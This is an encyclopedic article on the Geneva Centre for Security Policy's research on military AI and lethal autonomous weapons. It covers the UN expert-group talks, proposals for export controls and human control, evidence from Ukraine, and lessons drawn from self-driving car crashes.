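# The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's papers on military AI and autonomous weapons

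## The centre, its publications and the debate on autonomous weapons

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is a foundation in Geneva that trains officials, hosts talks between governments and publishes research on international security. Since 2018 its authors have written repeatedly about artificial intelligence in war, especially lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The centre also takes part in those talks, so it helps to know whether a text gives its author's view or the centre's.

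### The foundation and its series

The idea for the centre goes back to November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met near Geneva. Switzerland afterwards set up a nine-month course in security policy for Swiss and foreign officials. According to the GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Adolf Ogi, then a member of the Swiss government, initiated the foundation in 1995 to make this work permanent. A year later it became Switzerland's practical contribution to the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of cooperation with countries outside the alliance. The Swiss government still supports the centre. At the end of 2025 the centre's Foundation Council had 55 member states, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Ukraine, plus the Canton of Geneva. Most members send an ambassador.

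The centre's original mission was teaching. In 2025 it supported 1,960 people from more than 130 countries through 85 seminars and workshops. Its mediation staff also ran 25 rounds of discreet dialogue on matters such as the Arctic and peace between Armenia and Azerbaijan. A separate department does the research and advises governments, international organisations and firms. Some of the centre's partners have a direct interest in military technology. The GCSP's *Building Peace Through Policy* describes a project on defence innovation with the Swiss Armed Forces and Stanford University.

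The centre publishes its research in five series. The Geneva Papers are the longest. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) is no. 37, and the previous 36 run from 28 to 75 pages, according to the list at its end. One of them, by Nils Melzer, dealt with drones and unmanned robots in warfare as early as 2013. The Strategic Security Analyses are much shorter. Each gives the background to a current problem, sets out the main issues and ends with policy recommendations. *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (Chertoff, 2018) was issue 2, and *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) was issue 45. The Analyses also have fewer notes, with 20 in Chertoff's paper compared with 368 in Rickli and Knappe's.

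Policy Briefs concentrate on recommendations for a single problem. A recent one, *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026), draws its lessons from the zone between the two Koreas. In Focus notes are quick, often critical analyses, and Tailored Studies meet the needs of a particular partner. Staff and fellows also publish much of their work elsewhere. Eleven of the twenty entries on the opening page of the GCSP's *Publications* first appeared with another publisher.

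The recent papers carry a standard notice that the views are the authors' own and may differ from those of the centre or its council members, and that the centre takes no responsibility for the accuracy of the information. The GCSP probably couldn't publish on weapons policy without such a notice, because the United States and China both sit on its council. Cummings's argument against a ban on AI in weapons is therefore her own position. She is an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, and the US Office of Naval Research sponsored part of the work. The centre has issued few texts in its own name. The two relevant here, both from 2024, are a statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and a submission to the UN Secretary-General.

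Jean-Marc Rickli, the centre's head of global and emerging risks, is involved in most of its work on military AI. He has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford, edits the Strategic Security Analyses and co-wrote two of the Geneva Papers on the subject. He also represents the GCSP at the UN expert group and sits on an advisory board on digitalisation for the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces. Chertoff thanks him for comments. Agreement among the papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected authors would be.

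### Weapons that select targets and software that advises

*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines autonomous weapons as weapons "capable of selecting and applying force to targets without human intervention". In the simplest case, a person launches the weapon towards an area, its sensors search the area, and its software compares the sensor data with a target description. The weapon strikes if they match. The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will strike or when.

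Some weapons already come close to this. Chertoff cites Harpy and Harop, Israeli drones that circle over an area, find targets and attack them. China and Azerbaijan are among the countries that have used them. He also lists a South Korean sentry gun with automated targeting and a British missile, Brimstone, with an "indirect targeting" mode. Chertoff calls several of these systems semi-autonomous and treats autonomy as growing with each new model. This gradual growth is a large part of why states have never agreed on a definition. At a UN meeting in 2015, India asked at what point a gradually improving weapon becomes a new one that needs a legal review, according to a report by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015).

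A weapon can be autonomous without the kind of AI behind chatbots. Cummings writes that the vast majority of AI in weapons today follows rules that programmers wrote by hand, although armed forces are working hard to adopt systems that learn from data.

Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system formally leaves the order to attack to a human commander. It might sort intelligence, rank possible targets or propose a plan, and the commander decides whether to act on it. Blanchard and Goussac nevertheless see a common concern, because both technologies change people's role in decisions to use force. If an officer approves a long list of suggested targets with no time or information to question any of them, the system differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon. Diplomats have still kept the two separate because of the treaty under which they meet.

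### The convention and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1981. It applies two general rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, to particular weapons. These rules forbid indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The convention is a framework, and the bans and limits are in its protocols on mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, explosive remnants of war, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. A rule on autonomous weapons could become a further protocol.

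After Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoriums on autonomous weapons in 2013, Brazil and France suggested that the CCW take up the question. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the treaty's members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is also open to other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, which is how a foundation like the GCSP can take part. In 2019 it adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Since 2024 it has worked on what its chair calls a rolling text, a draft of the points on which states provisionally agree, under a mandate that runs to the end of 2026.

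The group works by consensus, as its informal predecessor did. The predecessor's 2016 mandate, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces, let the experts agree on recommendations "by consensus". In practice a text passes only if no participating state objects, so one government can block what all the others want. Heinemann, in *Missing the Window of Opportunity*, a piece for the Munich Security Conference, concludes that agreement in the CCW is unlikely for this reason and that supporters of regulation may have to set norms in another forum. However, a text that every military power has accepted is worth more than one that the main producers of these weapons have not joined. Blanchard and Goussac report that a small group of mostly Western states regards the CCW as the only acceptable place for the discussion.

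The group's remit is also narrow, covering lethal autonomous weapons mainly in relation to humanitarian law and leaving out decision-support systems. According to Blanchard and Goussac, most states also regard wider security questions as outside the remit. It has therefore been unclear whether several of the GCSP's recurring themes, such as the spread of these weapons to armed groups and unintended escalation, belong in the one forum where the centre formally speaks.

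### How the centre's work reaches officials

Rickli took those themes to the CCW before the GGE existed. On 16 April 2015 he spoke to the second meeting of experts about strategic stability and non-state actors. According to Chertoff, he warned that autonomous weapons would be valuable to armed groups, which might use them for terrorism and indiscriminate violence. Chertoff describes him as the GCSP's expert, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists him under King's College London, where he taught before joining the centre. The speaker listed for the GCSP that week was the lawyer William Boothby, in the session on humanitarian law.

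At the meeting, delegates took the point about armed groups seriously. Stop Killer Robots reports that Iraq described how Islamic State had bought armed drones on the black market and asked how anyone could keep autonomous weapons from terrorists. Jordan backed the question. China wanted to hear more about swarms, and Greece asked Rickli whether victims could trace such an attack to whoever launched it. Three years later the interest had faded, and Chertoff counted only "a few throwaway lines" on non-state actors at the GGE's session of April 2018. That summer Rickli published *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability* (Rickli, 2018) for a wider UN readership in the magazine *UN Special*.

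The centre first addressed the GGE in its own name on 5 March 2024. The GCSP (2024) told delegates that the world was already "dangerously close to the full realisation of LAWS", and asked them to use evidence from Ukraine and Gaza instead of hypothetical cases. It called for regulation and said that the CCW remained the right place to negotiate it. It mainly asked states to spell out what human control requires, warning that they would otherwise settle for "nominal human control", with a person in the loop who cannot really judge what the machine proposes. It cited a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, for its claim that the components of a basic autonomous weapon are widely available. It named no source for its claim that there was clear evidence that AI-enabled targeting does not reduce civilian casualties.

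Outside the UN, the main gatherings have been the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in February 2023. They cover military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The GCSP organised a panel on drone swarms at the first summit. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, it ran a workshop with the George C. Marshall Center on what happens when AI is combined with synthetic biology and neurotechnology. Two GCSP staff members, Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury, previewed the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, in *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026), published by Just Security.

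The summits' achievements are modest. The Seoul document committed its supporters to little beyond further discussion, and Blanchard and Goussac judge the results of such initiatives too general to have normative effect. The organisers did not invite Russia to the first two summits. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, the Singapore school of international studies, reports that the third summit's outcome document won less support than its predecessors and questions whether there will be a fourth summit. Attention has since moved back to the UN, where states held their first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), which the centre lists among its publications, describes these exchanges as a possible single forum for the whole subject, though great-power reluctance is an obstacle.

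The centre's own initiative is the Geneva Process on AI Principles. By 2022, the US Department of Defense, NATO and the European Union had all published principles or guidelines for military AI, often using words such as responsibility, traceability and reliability. *The Geneva Process on AI Principles* calls these principles "few, vague, and heterogenous", and the GCSP set out to establish what they mean in law and in engineering. In June 2022, nineteen experts, together with representatives of NATO, the EU, the International Committee of the Red Cross and several states, met to look for where the principles touch international law. In November, 25 technical specialists from governments, industry, academia and NATO worked through cases to see how a principle could guide the design, development and use of a system. The centre and the Swiss mission then presented the findings to NATO officials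 at a working breakfast in December.

The process's written output is a series of nine articles on the law-of-war blog *Articles of War*, on subjects such as the legal review of AI weapons, bias in AI systems and the use of rules of engagement to govern military AI. The process has produced no agreed text. The nineteen experts at its first workshop came from Europe, Oceania and the Americas, so they could hardly speak for the Asian powers that are building these systems. The process did help to form a fairly small network. Netta Goussac, who co-wrote the SIPRI report, attended the first workshop, and Cleobury, the GCSP's head of arms control, commented on the report.

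### Main texts by date

- October 2018: Chertoff on export controls to keep autonomous weapons from non-state groups, Strategic Security Analysis 2.
- March 2024: the centre's statement to the GGE on human control.
- 2024: the centre's submission to the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons.
- 2024: *The War in Ukraine*, by Rickli and his co-author Federico Mantellassi, on how new technologies have fared in that war, Geneva Paper 34.
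- February 2026: Cummings on the lessons of self-driving cars for AI in weapons, Strategic Security Analysis 45.
- April 2026: Rickli and Knappe on AI agents in military affairs, Geneva Paper 37.

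## Proposals to restrict autonomous weapons

In 2018, the UN debate was mostly about whether states should ban autonomous weapons. Chertoff, a Harvard law student who had been a young fellow at the GCSP that spring, addressed the narrower problem of keeping the weapons away from terrorists and other armed groups. He doubted that the risk of terrorists acquiring them would persuade any state to stop developing them, so he proposed restricting who could obtain them. Later GCSP papers dealt with what states should promise each other about human control and where they should negotiate those commitments.

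### Export controls

Chertoff thought armed groups were more likely than states to use lethal autonomous weapons disastrously. A professional army wants a weapon to be predictable before putting it into service, which slows adoption. A terrorist group need not care whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, and may even want to kill indiscriminately. Such groups had also sought advanced weapons before, partly for prestige. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, and Hezbollah has flown Iranian military drones since 2004.

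Chertoff proposed controlling exports of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states keep common lists of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the listed items into its national law, so companies need a licence to export them. Members also tell each other about sales to non-members and about licences they have refused. Listing LAWS would not ban them, and manufacturers could still sell them to approved governments. Chertoff favoured the Arrangement mainly because it already existed, while a new export regime would take years to negotiate.

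Before listing a dual-use item, Wassenaar members consider whether it is available outside the membership, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another export regime already covers it. Chertoff thought military LAWS did well on all four criteria. No other regime covered them, he wrote, and little development took place outside the member states and the countries that align their controls with Wassenaar's. With so few producers, governments could keep track of exports. A definition would need careful drafting, but he expected this to be easier than at the UN, where some states feared that broad wording would restrict their own programmes. An export list could even include nearly autonomous weapons, since members would only have to license them. He left out self-spreading malware because every victim receives a copy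 of the code.

The claim about availability was weak even in 2018. Chertoff's examples of producers were South Korea and Britain, both members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Harpy and Harop drones in the same paper come from Israel, which follows Wassenaar's lists without being a member. China, which has used such drones, is not a member either. Chertoff cited a news report of Tencent's estimate that the world had only 300,000 AI engineers as evidence that expertise was scarce. That may be too few for industry, but an armed group needs only a handful. Wassenaar also decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could have vetoed the proposal much as it could veto a treaty in the CCW.

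Wassenaar's separate munitions list already covered missiles and military drones in general, so a new control would have mattered most for components and software. The members had made a serious mistake with a software control in 2013, when they tried to restrict the export of surveillance products and included technology for developing "intrusion software". The wording could be read to cover any code that exploits a software vulnerability. Security researchers write and exchange such code to find and repair faults, so the control threatened their work. The technology was also so widespread outside the membership that effective control of transfers was unrealistic. Chertoff judged that the text failed three of the four criteria. After researchers protested, the US government persuaded the other members to accept narrower wording and exemptions in December 2017, although some complaints remained.

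Chertoff concluded that members should define items carefully rather than leave dual-use code unregulated. The 2013 episode is a bigger problem for his proposal than he acknowledged. The software that steers a drone and recognises objects in its camera image has many civilian uses, from inspecting crops to filming cyclists. A definition that covers only finished military systems would spare civilian research but miss the parts an armed group might use to build a weapon, while one broad enough to include those parts would risk repeating the mistake of 2013.

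### Whether armed groups can build their own

Critics could also object that armed groups have no need to import LAWS, because they can modify commercial drones. Chertoff called this arguably the most significant criticism. His reply drew on Brian Jackson's work on how terrorist groups adopt technology. A group that develops a weapon itself, rather than acquiring it from outside, needs explicit knowledge, such as a blueprint or a published algorithm, which it can find on the internet. It also needs tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from working with the technology, which the internet does not provide.

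Chertoff inferred from known cases that groups such as drug cartels and Islamic State could not build effective lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the near future and would have to get them from elsewhere, which export controls could make harder. A Mexican cartel had hung a bomb from a drone on a string and fitted a separate radio detonator. Islamic State showed little skill in delivering munitions by drone, and its hackers got most of their tools from the dark web because they were bad at writing their own. The group fired chemical weapons from 2015, but only after Sunni militants in Iraq had worked on them for nearly two decades.

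The chemical weapons also show that a group can acquire tacit knowledge given enough time. Chertoff had already argued that terrorists can tolerate unreliable weapons, which lowers the skill they need. He conceded that crude drones can be useful but said they lack the force and prestige that armed groups want. This claim about the groups' preferences does little to show what they can build.

Since 2022, armed groups have done much more with commercial drones than Chertoff's examples suggested. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, it used small drones to drop explosives on observation towers along the Gaza border. Resistance forces in Myanmar have formed drone units that use commercial and home-made aircraft. The war in Ukraine has also given many soldiers and volunteers experience in building armed drones, the kind of knowledge Chertoff thought was missing.

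However, drones that people pilot are not LAWS. The GCSP's *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) asserts that more non-state actors can now develop and deploy "increasingly autonomous capabilities", but gives no example. The centre also considered it unlikely at the time that even states had used such weapons fully autonomously. By November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists had reported a few uses of drones that can strike independently, but no widespread deployment. Chertoff probably underestimated what armed groups could do with commercial parts. It is less clear whether they can yet build a weapon that selects its own targets.

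Rickli and Knappe's 2026 view that AI agents lower the need for expertise weakens Chertoff's reply further. He thought armed groups had particular trouble with software, and an agent that writes and corrects code can replace some of the experience they lack. But someone still has to obtain the parts, assemble the drone and test it with explosives on board.

Chertoff claimed only that export controls raise the cost of acquiring weapons, and compared the controls to overlapping sieves. Such controls might stop a dealer from diverting an advanced weapon to a terrorist group, but they would not have kept drones from Hezbollah, because Iran supplied them deliberately and is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

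### Commitments between rivals

In *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, Nadibaidze (2022) proposed that the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), who include Russia and the United States, adopt a political declaration that people will keep control over AI-driven weapons. Unlike a treaty, the declaration would not be legally binding. Nadibaidze was a doctoral researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, and her essay had shared first prize in a competition that the OSCE ran with a Hamburg institute. The GCSP and MGIMO, Moscow's diplomatic university, were partners in the competition.

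She was concerned that armed forces were changing the accepted role of people in war without any public decision to do so. Many European states already used air defences that automate parts of identifying and attacking a target, and this had reduced what their operators could judge for themselves. Governments also used the same words for different things. France, Russia and Britain all said they would keep weapons under human control. But France proposed to prohibit only "fully" autonomous weapons, and Britain called a system autonomous only if it understood a commander's higher-level intent, a far more demanding test than most governments use. One state could therefore build a weapon that it considered well controlled, while its neighbour considered it autonomous and hurried to match it.

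OSCE members would begin by exchanging information on how they use such weapons. The OSCE already had voluntary measures of this kind for cyber security. Members would then agree on a common definition of human control and put it in a declaration or a manual of good practice, possibly as part of the Vienna Document, the OSCE's agreement on military transparency. Nadibaidze expected this to avoid the dispute over how to define LAWS, which was holding up the CCW.

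However, a promise of human control is hard to check, as one of her examples shows. In March 2021 a UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but outsiders could not easily tell whether anyone had used them that way. The focus on human control also has not ended disagreement over definitions at the UN. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026), most states in the GGE supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025, but they disagreed over whether humanitarian law already requires such control or whether it is merely a useful way to comply.

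The GCSP published the essay in January 2022, the month before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the OSCE's parliamentary assembly and its security forum formally discussed military AI from 2019 to 2021 but have not done so recently. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, thinks the Vienna Document is unlikely to be updated. He recommends voluntary steps that reveal less, such as exchanging information on budgets and doctrine, demonstrating new equipment, and using existing contact points to explain accidents. For example, a state could show that a vehicle steers itself without sharing the software.

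Miotto's article cites Nadibaidze's essay in a note, with three other works on confidence-building measures, but does not discuss her proposal. Miotto and Nadibaidze had written an article together in 2023, so the citation is weak evidence of her idea's wider influence.

AI can also help rivals to keep an agreement they already have. Bosack, a former deputy secretary of the UN Command's armistice commission in Korea, examined South Korea's plan to monitor the demilitarised zone with drones, ground robots and AI-equipped cameras. The zone is 240 km long and holds an estimated two million mines and unexploded munitions, and South Korea's shrinking population leaves fewer soldiers to patrol it. The machines would at first work alongside soldiers, then under operators in the rear, and eventually on their own unless a problem arose. Bosack sees the appeal, but the 1953 armistice has no provisions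 for uncrewed systems, so the North could treat each new machine as a violation. Cameras can also mistake a work party's axes for small arms. He recommends that the parties write the permitted systems into their agreements before deploying them, and that people directly control anything armed or mobile, while fixed surveillance equipment may run autonomously. Such rules are easier to specify for one strip of land than for the world, but they may not be easier to keep. The two Koreas agreed in 2018 to ban drones near the line between them, and both have since abandoned that agreement.

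### The choice of forum

By 2023 several UN bodies were discussing parts of military AI, but none was negotiating rules for it. The GCSP's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2023), an In Focus note by Simon Cleobury, reviewed the forums where states could address the subject as a whole. Cleobury thought a new body open to companies and civil society would be ideal, but expected many governments to object to another institution. The Conference on Disarmament, Geneva's standing forum for arms control negotiations, could rarely agree on anything, and the UN Disarmament Commission met for only three weeks a year. States that wanted a treaty on LAWS could negotiate one among themselves, but it would be less effective without the main military powers.

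That left the General Assembly as the more realistic place for a working group, like those it had set up for cyber security and space. Cleobury predicted that a resolution on military AI could come soon and that a new process would take a few more years. He advised diplomats to use every existing forum until then and see what worked.

The GCSP gave similar advice in its own name in May 2024, in response to the Secretary-General's call for views on LAWS. It supported the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. It hoped to secure at least the prohibition fairly soon. Cummings, by contrast, argued against a ban in a later GCSP paper.

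The first tier is easier to accept because humanitarian law already forbids using a weapon that cannot comply with it. Deciding which weapons belong in that tier is harder. The centre reported agreement in the GGE on the basic idea, whereas Bruun and colleagues describe growing support and a continuing dispute over which weapons and uses to prohibit. States also had not settled which weapons the rules would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most others feared this would leave a loophole for weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. Others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could exclude too many weapons.

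The centre wanted the GGE to use its current mandate to recommend a legally binding instrument. It advised against starting parallel negotiations in the General Assembly, which it thought unlikely to produce a prohibition "ratified by all the major states". If the GGE failed, the centre expected a large majority to support negotiations in the Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In the meantime, it suggested that the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, hold a yearly session on military AI and add the subject to its agenda as an eighth thematic cluster, so that states could propose resolutions on military AI in general, not only on LAWS.

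### What states decided

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI beyond LAWS. Bruun and colleagues count replies from 31 states, compared with 73 for the earlier request for views on LAWS, and suggest that governments had less developed positions on the broader topic. In June 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a dedicated process. That December the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which took place in June 2026.

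These steps fit Cleobury's forecast and the centre's wish for a broader discussion alongside the GGE, but they are not evidence that either influenced the outcome. The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored both resolutions, had been promoting the subject through their REAIM summits since 2023, and they secured the resolutions without an eighth cluster.

On LAWS, most states followed the order the centre had recommended, again for their own reasons. In May 2025, 96 states took part in two days of Assembly consultations in New York. Delegates could discuss matters that the CCW largely leaves aside, including the spread of the weapons to armed groups, which Chertoff had found neglected seven years earlier. Most delegates still saw the New York talks as a complement to those in Geneva. In September, 42 members of the CCW declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations based on the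 GGE's rolling text. The Assembly's next resolution on LAWS, in December 2025, passed by 164 votes to 6 but scheduled no further meeting. The United States, which had supported the previous year's text, joined Russia in voting against the new one, and China abstained.

The GGE did not make the recommendation the centre had hoped for. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the group's September 2026 report as heavily watered down. The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference in November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed negotiations. Løvold reports that a clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028, but that the United States and Russia gradually weakened the proposal over the week.

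Løvold, writing for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, gives a detailed account of the last night of talks, which took place behind closed doors. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, which correspond to the two tiers, had been removed. States agreed to develop an instrument by consensus within two years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. ABC News quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", and Stop Killer Robots lamenting a "watered-down mandate".

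The GGE has had time to agree on a binding instrument and has not done so, so by the centre's own test it is now time to consider the General Assembly. But the two-year extension lets governments repeat the centre's 2024 argument that a parallel process would be premature, and the centre never specified how long states should wait. Løvold thinks states that are serious about binding rules must now negotiate outside the CCW. States did this for the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which were both negotiated outside the UN. A treaty on LAWS could probably win a large majority in the Assembly, but after the December 2025 vote it would be surprising if Russia or the United States joined it.

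## Human control and the reliability of AI in weapons

While diplomats argued over how to describe human control, the war in Ukraine gave both armies a practical reason to reduce it. Each side jams the radio links that the other's drone pilots usually need, so a drone that can finish its attack after losing the link is more useful. GCSP authors have disagreed about whether people can keep control of such weapons and whether control during an attack is even the right safeguard.

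### Autonomy in Ukraine

Rickli and Mantellassi (2024), in *The War in Ukraine*, found that AI was less important in the first two years after Russia's full-scale invasion than enthusiasts had expected. AI had helped Ukraine most by sorting information. The GIS Arta software, for example, combines data from drones, smartphones and rangefinders and passes each target to the most suitable gun nearby, which cut the time from call to firing almost ten-fold. But soldiers still uploaded much of the army's data by hand, and units struggled to share it. Rickli and Mantellassi concluded that Ukraine had needed more tanks, mine-clearing equipment and training time for its failed 2023 offensive, "not more AI".

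The paper's evidence of autonomous attacks was limited to scattered reports. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military equipment, and had reportedly done so without human involvement when jamming cut off its operator. A new version of Russia's Lancet drone could reportedly find its own targets and fly in swarms, although the paper considers true swarming, in which drones adjust to one another, still out of reach. It also acknowledges that it is hard to tell how autonomous any particular weapon is. The centre's submission to the UN Secretary-General a month later cites the paper three times but calls fully autonomous use unlikely, so the Saker Scout reports evidently did not convince whoever drafted it.

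Rickli and Mantellassi expected weapons to become more autonomous. Ukraine was losing around 90% of its drones, many of them to jamming and air defences, and each improvement in jamming made autonomy more attractive. They thought the pressures of an intense war were stronger than the ethical objections to autonomous weapons.

In *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare* (2025), Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, saw this prediction starting to come true. He cited evidence from that summer of drones that steered themselves through the last part of an attack to get past jamming. If the pilot has already picked the target, such a drone is not yet a lethal autonomous weapon. He also noted that both armies had begun flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, which no one can jam. The cables are awkward on a battlefield, but they keep the pilot in control,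 so autonomy is not the only way to get past jamming.

### Speed and nominal control

The GCSP's 2024 submission focused more on speed than on jamming. Armed forces are turning to complex software to gather information, decide and act faster than their opponents. As the pace rises, the people in charge have less time to understand what is happening around a target. They also tend to trust a machine's suggestions more than the evidence warrants (automation bias) and to leave hard moral choices to it. These tendencies get worse under stress, heavy workloads and short deadlines, and when the machine already does most of the work. The result may be the "nominal human control" that the centre had already warned the GGE about. The centre saw similar problems in Gospel and Lavender, the targeting systems Israel has used in Gaza.

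Suppose, for illustration, that a system proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. An officer with time to check might reject eight of the 10, while a hurried officer who trusts the system might reject only one. A person is in the loop in both cases, but the hurried officer approves nine mistaken attacks and the other approves two. If just one of the 100 targets were wrong, an officer who approved everything would approve one mistaken attack. The value of human control therefore depends partly on how reliable the machine is, which the submission does not estimate.

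The submission also offers little evidence. It cites a single article for its statement that research has "repeatedly shown" automation bias, and the same 2018 blog post for both the effects of stress and the prediction that people will lose meaningful control. Automation bias is well established in fields such as aviation, but the centre offers no measurements from military targeting.

The centre again asked states to spell out what control requires, including limits on what a weapon may do and where. A state might, for example, allow an autonomous weapon to attack only in a small area for a short time, so that its commander can know what is there. The centre did not propose any specific limits.

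### Lessons from self-driving cars

Cummings examined the reliability of the AI itself by studying crashes of self-driving cars. Armed forces rarely publish the failures of their AI, but US regulators require companies to report these crashes. Both cars and weapons may use neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to recognise what their sensors detect. Most of the self-driving cars had operated in San Francisco, and Cummings divided the 2023 crashes in California into four groups.

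| Type of crash | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind hits it |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | The car responds badly to something another road user does |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car detects a cyclist but takes an unsafe path |

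Cummings illustrates the second group with an accident in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but struck her, and she fell underneath it. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet, and she spent almost a year in hospital. According to Cummings, the car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier but sped up. Its cameras had detected the woman and its accelerometers had registered the impact, but once she was out of sight the software no longer took her into account, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped to look.

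Engineers designing the self-driving cars had expected missed detections and planning mistakes, but not the two larger groups of faults, which appeared only after the cars were on public roads. Cummings infers that armed forces that test AI weapons only in simulation will also miss serious faults.

### Crash shares and crash rates

She is concerned that half of the self-driving cars' crashes involved another vehicle hitting them from behind, compared with about 30% for human drivers. But rear-end collisions could make up a larger share of self-driving cars' crashes and still happen less often per mile than they do with human drivers. For example, if self-driving cars had 2 crashes per million miles and half were rear-end collisions, they would have 1 rear-end collision per million miles. If human drivers had 4 crashes per million miles and 30% were rear-end collisions, they would have 1.2.

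Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes figures about its own cars that show something similar. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 989 injury crashes of the types it lists over the same distance, 169 of them (17%) between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. Its cars had 167, of which 88 (53%) were front-to-rear. Front-to-rear crashes therefore made up about three times as large a share of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, although there were 48% fewer of them. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

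These are Waymo's own estimates, and the company acknowledges that no comparison is perfect. For instance, it has to estimate how many injuries human drivers never report to the police. But it publishes the identifiers of its crashes so that others can check the counts, and the differences are too large to be explained by modest errors in the method. The figures also partly support Cummings. Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, compared with a 96% reduction at intersections, so sudden braking may still be a weakness.

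Cummings also responds to such statistics by arguing that no company operates a truly self-driving car, because remote staff interpret confusing scenes for the cars or take over the driving. On this view, Waymo's record reflects cars and people working together. It would therefore provide little evidence about a weapon that has lost contact with its operators, the situation that makes autonomy attractive in Ukraine.

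Her concern about rear-end collisions looks weaker when crashes are counted per mile, but her case for physical testing does not depend on that concern, because one serious unforeseen fault is enough to show that simulation can miss problems.

### Generative AI and the hazard chart

Cummings is more worried about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, especially when it can make a plan and carry it out. She compares the risks of AI systems on a chart. The vertical axis shows safety-criticality, or how badly a failure could hurt someone, and the horizontal axis shows non-determinism, or how much a system's outputs can vary for the same input. A robot vacuum cleaner is near the bottom because its failure would do little harm. Shopping recommendations are also low, a mental-health chatbot is around the middle, and medical transcription is in the high-risk zone. Self-driving cars and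 autonomous aircraft are near the top right. Generative AI in weapons is above them, in the most dangerous corner.

The chart is useful for sorting systems, but Cummings placed them by judgement, and non-determinism is not the same as unreliability. A landmine is completely deterministic, but it will explode under a child as well as a soldier. A system whose wording varies between answers may still be right every time.

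Her case against generative AI cites research from the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. She writes that such models cannot reliably do mathematics, reason about space, apply common sense to physical situations or check their own work. The claim about mathematics is out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements that include AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. It also lists a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Her figure for spatial reasoning, 53% at best, was weak from the start, because she gives it for GPT-4 but takes it from a study of programs that draw pictures from written descriptions.

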